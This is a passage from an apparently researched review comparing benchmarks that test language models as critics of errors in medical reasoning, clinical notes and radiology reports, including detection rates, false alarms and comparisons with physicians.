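If this biases the results, it probably raises the scores of the voting models. At least two of them disagreed with the physician on each dropped case, and they would probably have disagreed again as critics and lost points. If the physician was too strict, dropping the case makes the test more accurate and the higher scores are deserved. But if the physician was right, the test has lost some of its hardest cases, ones that several leading models get wrong.

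That second possibility matters most for real errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written text with errors that the whole model family fails to recognise. A vote by models removes some of the evidence of these shared blind spots.

Dropping these cases probably had a modest effect on scores. They make up 10.7% of completed annotations. If GPT-5.4 had scored 50 on them, a pessimistic assumption equal to the level of random flagging, including them would lower its score from 75.4 to about 73. A change of that size could reorder the leading critics, but it would not close the 16-point gap between the frontier and open groups.

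GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 also helped to write the generated chains, so as critics they sometimes judged their own reasoning. There is no obvious sign that they accept their own sound steps more readily, since both accept sound steps at about the same rate as GPT-5.4, which wrote none of the chains. The released data include the votes and the reasons for dropping cases, so other researchers can apply a different rule and see how the scores change.

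### Planted errors in clinical notes

The best-known outside test, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), also uses planted errors, but people wrote them. It contains 3,848 clinical texts, each with one error or none. Most are exam cases into which annotators with medical backgrounds wrote a wrong answer. The other 488 are real notes from three American hospital systems, and medical students altered half of them.

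A model has to say whether the text contains an error and, if so, in which sentence. This is close to judging single reasoning steps, except that the sentences describe a patient and rarely set out an argument. Two doctors did the same task on 569 of the 925 test texts. The table compares the doctors' results with those of some models of the time.

| Reader | Texts judged correctly (%) | Right sentence, or rightly no error (%) |
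|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6 | 65.9 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| o1-mini | 69.1 | 59.7 |
| o1-preview | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1 | 35.4 |

Both doctors beat every model, but the second doctor beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet only narrowly, and the margin over that model was also small for finding the sentence with the error. The doctors also misjudged more texts than one might expect, between a fifth and just over a quarter. The models are now old, so the table doesn't show that doctors still lead.

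MedPRMBench has no comparable result for physicians working as critics. The 85% agreement between physicians allows a rough estimate, since scoring one against the other would give a PRMScore of about 85, roughly ten points above GPT-5.4's. This estimate is probably too high, because both physicians started from the same proposed labels and could accept them unchanged.

The errors planted in real notes for MEDEC are easier to find than many real errors because each had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. This requirement ensures that a reader can find the error, but a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient may record the findings selectively and choose a treatment to match, leaving little in the note to contradict the diagnosis.

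*MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) extended the task to Japanese. An automatic process planted errors in cases from the Japanese medical licensing exams, which gave 663 texts after filtering. Another 458 texts, in English, were selected from MEDEC, whose errors are also planted. The model must identify the sentence containing the error. The comparison with doctors uses figures already published for MEDEC.

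GPT-5 located 83.7% of the Japanese errors and 96.3% of the English ones. On the English texts, though, its F1 for detecting that a text contains an error was only 0.818. Since it found nearly all the errors, the low F1 must come from false alarms, and the figures imply that it flagged 44 to 50% of the error-free English texts. By the same calculation, it flagged at least 46% of the error-free Japanese ones. (Clinicians did not systematically check these texts, so a few of the flags may be valid.)

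This matches the results on MedPRMBench, where frontier critics find most errors but raise too many false alarms. GPT-5 also raised false alarms on texts with no planted errors, which suggests that they aren't limited to chains with several. The instruction in the prompt to "identify and correct any medical error" may have made them more likely.

In both MedRECT and Ghafouri's tests, medical training was also no substitute for a strong general model. In MedRECT, Qwen3-32B, a general model, located 72.5% of the Japanese errors. The best medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, located 62.1% despite being more than twice the size, and MedGemma 27B located 39.2%. In Ghafouri's tests, a general-purpose model outperformed MedGemma, which was the only one of the six judges to miss dangerous medication overdoses.

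MedRECT and MedPRMBench differ on whether reasoning at length helps. In MedRECT, Qwen3-32B located 72.5% of the Japanese errors with its thinking mode on and 48.0% with it off. Thinking also improved its result on the English texts by 10.3 points. On MedPRMBench, the open reasoning models had a slightly lower average PRMScore than the medical ones. MedRECT provides better evidence because it compares one model with itself, although some sampling settings also changed. Its results support the suspicion that MedPRMBench's fixed answer format held some reasoning models back.

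These studies overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. MedRECT's English texts come from MEDEC, as does one of the English sets that Zhang and Beheshti used. *MedErrBench* (2026) describes the field as mostly dependent on MEDEC and adds 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, each reviewed twice by clinicians.

Newer tests still tend to plant errors and use models to help select them. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into medical answers and had GPT-5.6 Luna check each one, with a further review by clinicians. An error counted as valid only if it could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. This rule makes sense for a safety test, but it excludes the minor errors that a critic would also encounter in practice.

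### Real errors in radiology reports

Radiology departments keep records of corrected reports, which makes real errors easier to collect. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, gathered 4,480 reports that radiologists at a Chinese hospital had later changed. They kept 1,363, which contained 1,551 errors. The models had to mark the faulty text, which is a more precise task than judging a whole report but doesn't involve steps of reasoning.

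The largest comparison with doctors used 100 of these reports, containing 120 errors, and 100 error-free ones. DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors. Junior radiologists averaged 80% and senior ones 78%, though the difference could be due to chance. Doctors from other specialties found 66%. DeepSeek-R1 had a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 1% for the junior radiologists and none for the senior ones.

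This result is much better than MedPRMBench would suggest, and the choice of errors helps to explain why. Zhou and colleagues excluded misdiagnoses, disputed reports and anything that a reader could confirm only by looking at the scan again. Most of the remaining errors are visible in the text, such as a wrong location or a missing word. The team also refined the prompt on 100 reports from the main test set, and the prompt named the types of error to look for.

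DeepSeek-R1 may have had a further advantage because it helped build the answer key. A junior radiologist marked the errors first, and models including DeepSeek-R1 then suggested others, which a senior radiologist accepted or rejected. An error that both the junior radiologist and DeepSeek-R1 overlooked could easily be missing from the key. As with the MedPRMBench vote, the senior radiologist's review limits the bias but can't recover errors that were never proposed.

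The study also allows a rare comparison between real and planted errors. Zhou and colleagues tested the two best models on English reports with 148 planted errors, as well as on the Chinese reports. The table compares those results with the results on the 1,431 real errors in the main test set.

| Error type | DeepSeek-R1, real (%) | DeepSeek-R1, planted (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planted (%) |
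|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 89 | 67 | 84 | 73 |
| Addition | 81 | 84 | 78 | 95 |
| Wrong meaning | 86 | 100 | 81 | 89 |
| Wrong location | 96 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Other | 94 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| **All** | **89** | **94** | **85** | **93** |

Both models found a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones, overall and for every type except omissions. But omissions make up 39% of the real errors and only 10% of the planted ones. If the planted errors had the same mix of types as the real ones, the models would have found about 85% and 86% of them, which is no better than their results on real errors. That estimate rests on only 15 planted omissions, and the two sets of errors also differ in language and hospital. Still, it shows that a different mix of error types can easily create an apparent gap between results on planted and real errors.

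The high detection rate for real omissions seems to conflict with Fox and colleagues' finding that judges of clinical notes overlook omissions. The difference is probably due to the exclusions, which left only omissions that a reader could recognise without the scan. Such omissions must leave a gap in the report itself, whereas Fox and colleagues' judges had to notice that a note lacked a fact from a long conversation.

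In *RadCoT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included errors closer to faulty reasoning. They took 1,170 errors from a Beijing hospital's quality records, and radiologists sorted them into five types. The largest type, with 310 cases, was errors of interpretation, such as a report that describes a large lung mass but recommends only observation. They tested seven models on 900 reports with errors and 300 without. A model got credit only if it found the right sentence, or the one next to it, and named the right type of error.

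With a plain prompt, the models averaged an F1 of 0.77 across all errors but only 0.57 on errors of interpretation, so they were worse at detecting real errors of judgment than slips in the text. A prompt that led them through six checks, such as whether the conclusion matches the findings, raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.75. MedPRMBench gave its critics only a general instruction, and a list of checks might improve their results too.

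Li and colleagues also estimated how such a system would perform where errors are rarer. They assumed that it catches 75% of faulty reports and passes 91% of sound ones. If 2% of reports contain an error, only about one in seven flagged reports would actually be faulty. If 20% do, about two in three would be. False alarms are therefore a problem with real errors, as they are in MedPRMBench, even for a system that wrongly flags far fewer items than GPT-5.4 does.

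Both radiology collections contain only mistakes that somebody in the department noticed, a limitation that planted errors avoid. They leave out the errors that radiologists overlook, which are the ones where a second reader would be most useful.

### Errors in models' own reasoning

In a hospital, a critic would check the steps of another model's reasoning about a patient, where any mistakes would be that model's own. None of these tests matches that situation. A search of 2026 preprints found no study of critics on naturally occurring errors in medical reasoning, but it didn't cover medical journals, so one may exist.

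MR-Ben (2024) is the closest older test. It tests how well models locate and explain errors in reasoning steps that other models generated, in medicine and other subjects. Zheng and colleagues point out that it treats all errors as one category, so it can't show which kinds of medical error critics miss. It also predates the frontier critics in MedPRMBench.

Clinicians have graded models' reasoning, which at least shows what natural errors look like. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 exam questions. It answered 93 correctly, and a medical professional on the team reviewed its reasoning on the other seven. The study didn't include a critic or compare the model's answers with doctors' answers.

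Several of the seven errors are subtle. In a case of a blocked leg artery, DeepSeek-R1 identifies the condition, its likely cause and the need for urgent surgery, but the right answer was to start heparin, a blood thinner, first. In another case, it diagnoses a skin disease correctly but chooses the alternative treatment over the standard one. Most of the steps in such reasoning are sound, and the error lies in the order or weight the model gives to reasonable options.

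Planted errors tend to be cruder than real ones. A corrupted chain in MedPRMBench has more than three wrong steps on average, starting around step 3, and some chains contain made-up test results or openly contradict the case. A critic that catches those might well miss the heparin error, which resembles a missed prerequisite, the type that the trained PRM is worst at detecting. But seven errors by one model are far too few to show what is typical, and the review covered only wrong answers, so it leaves out flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

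In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) came closer to judging single steps. They divided the handling of a kidney case into nine tasks, from summarising the problem to planning for complications. Four kidney specialists graded the work of four models on nine cases, without knowing which model had produced it. The grades were 0 for incorrect, 1 for reasonable but not ideal, and 2 for correct.

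The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses and planning treatment, averaging about 6.6 out of 8 across the sum of four grades. They did best at summarising the case and updating the diagnosis after test results, averaging 7.5. The weakness in listing diagnoses fits with MedPRMBench including narrowed differentials as an error type. But no critic tried to find these faults, and no doctor did the same tasks for comparison.

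The specialists' grades also show why researchers prefer to plant errors. The average of their four grades had a reliability of only 0.36, where 1 is perfect, which implies about 0.12 for a single specialist. Reliability was low partly because most of the work was good, which left few differences in quality for the specialists to agree on. Still, if experts can't agree on which natural steps are faulty, a critic's score against any one expert's grades would mean little.

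Natural errors may also fall outside the categories that test builders choose. In *ClinicalMC*, for example, one category of model error was failing to notice small but important changes in a patient's condition, such as a slight shift in a laboratory result. None of MedPRMBench's 14 error types focuses on this. The closest is distracting information, which its builders created by adding something misleading, whereas the models in *ClinicalMC* overlooked information already in the case.

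MedPRMBench's review records could provide a first test on natural errors. Before anyone used the original reasoning as an error-free chain, physicians judged it wrong in 12.2% of the records, or nearly 2,000. They marked the faulty steps and supplied corrections. The reasoning came from both experts and models, so it contains natural errors made by each.

The team then rewrote those steps, but the release includes the physicians' initial annotations. If it also includes the original wording, anyone could run the same critics on the uncorrected chains and compare their recall with the results on planted errors. Doctors would first need to independently confirm a sample of the marked steps, including cases that the models' vote removed.
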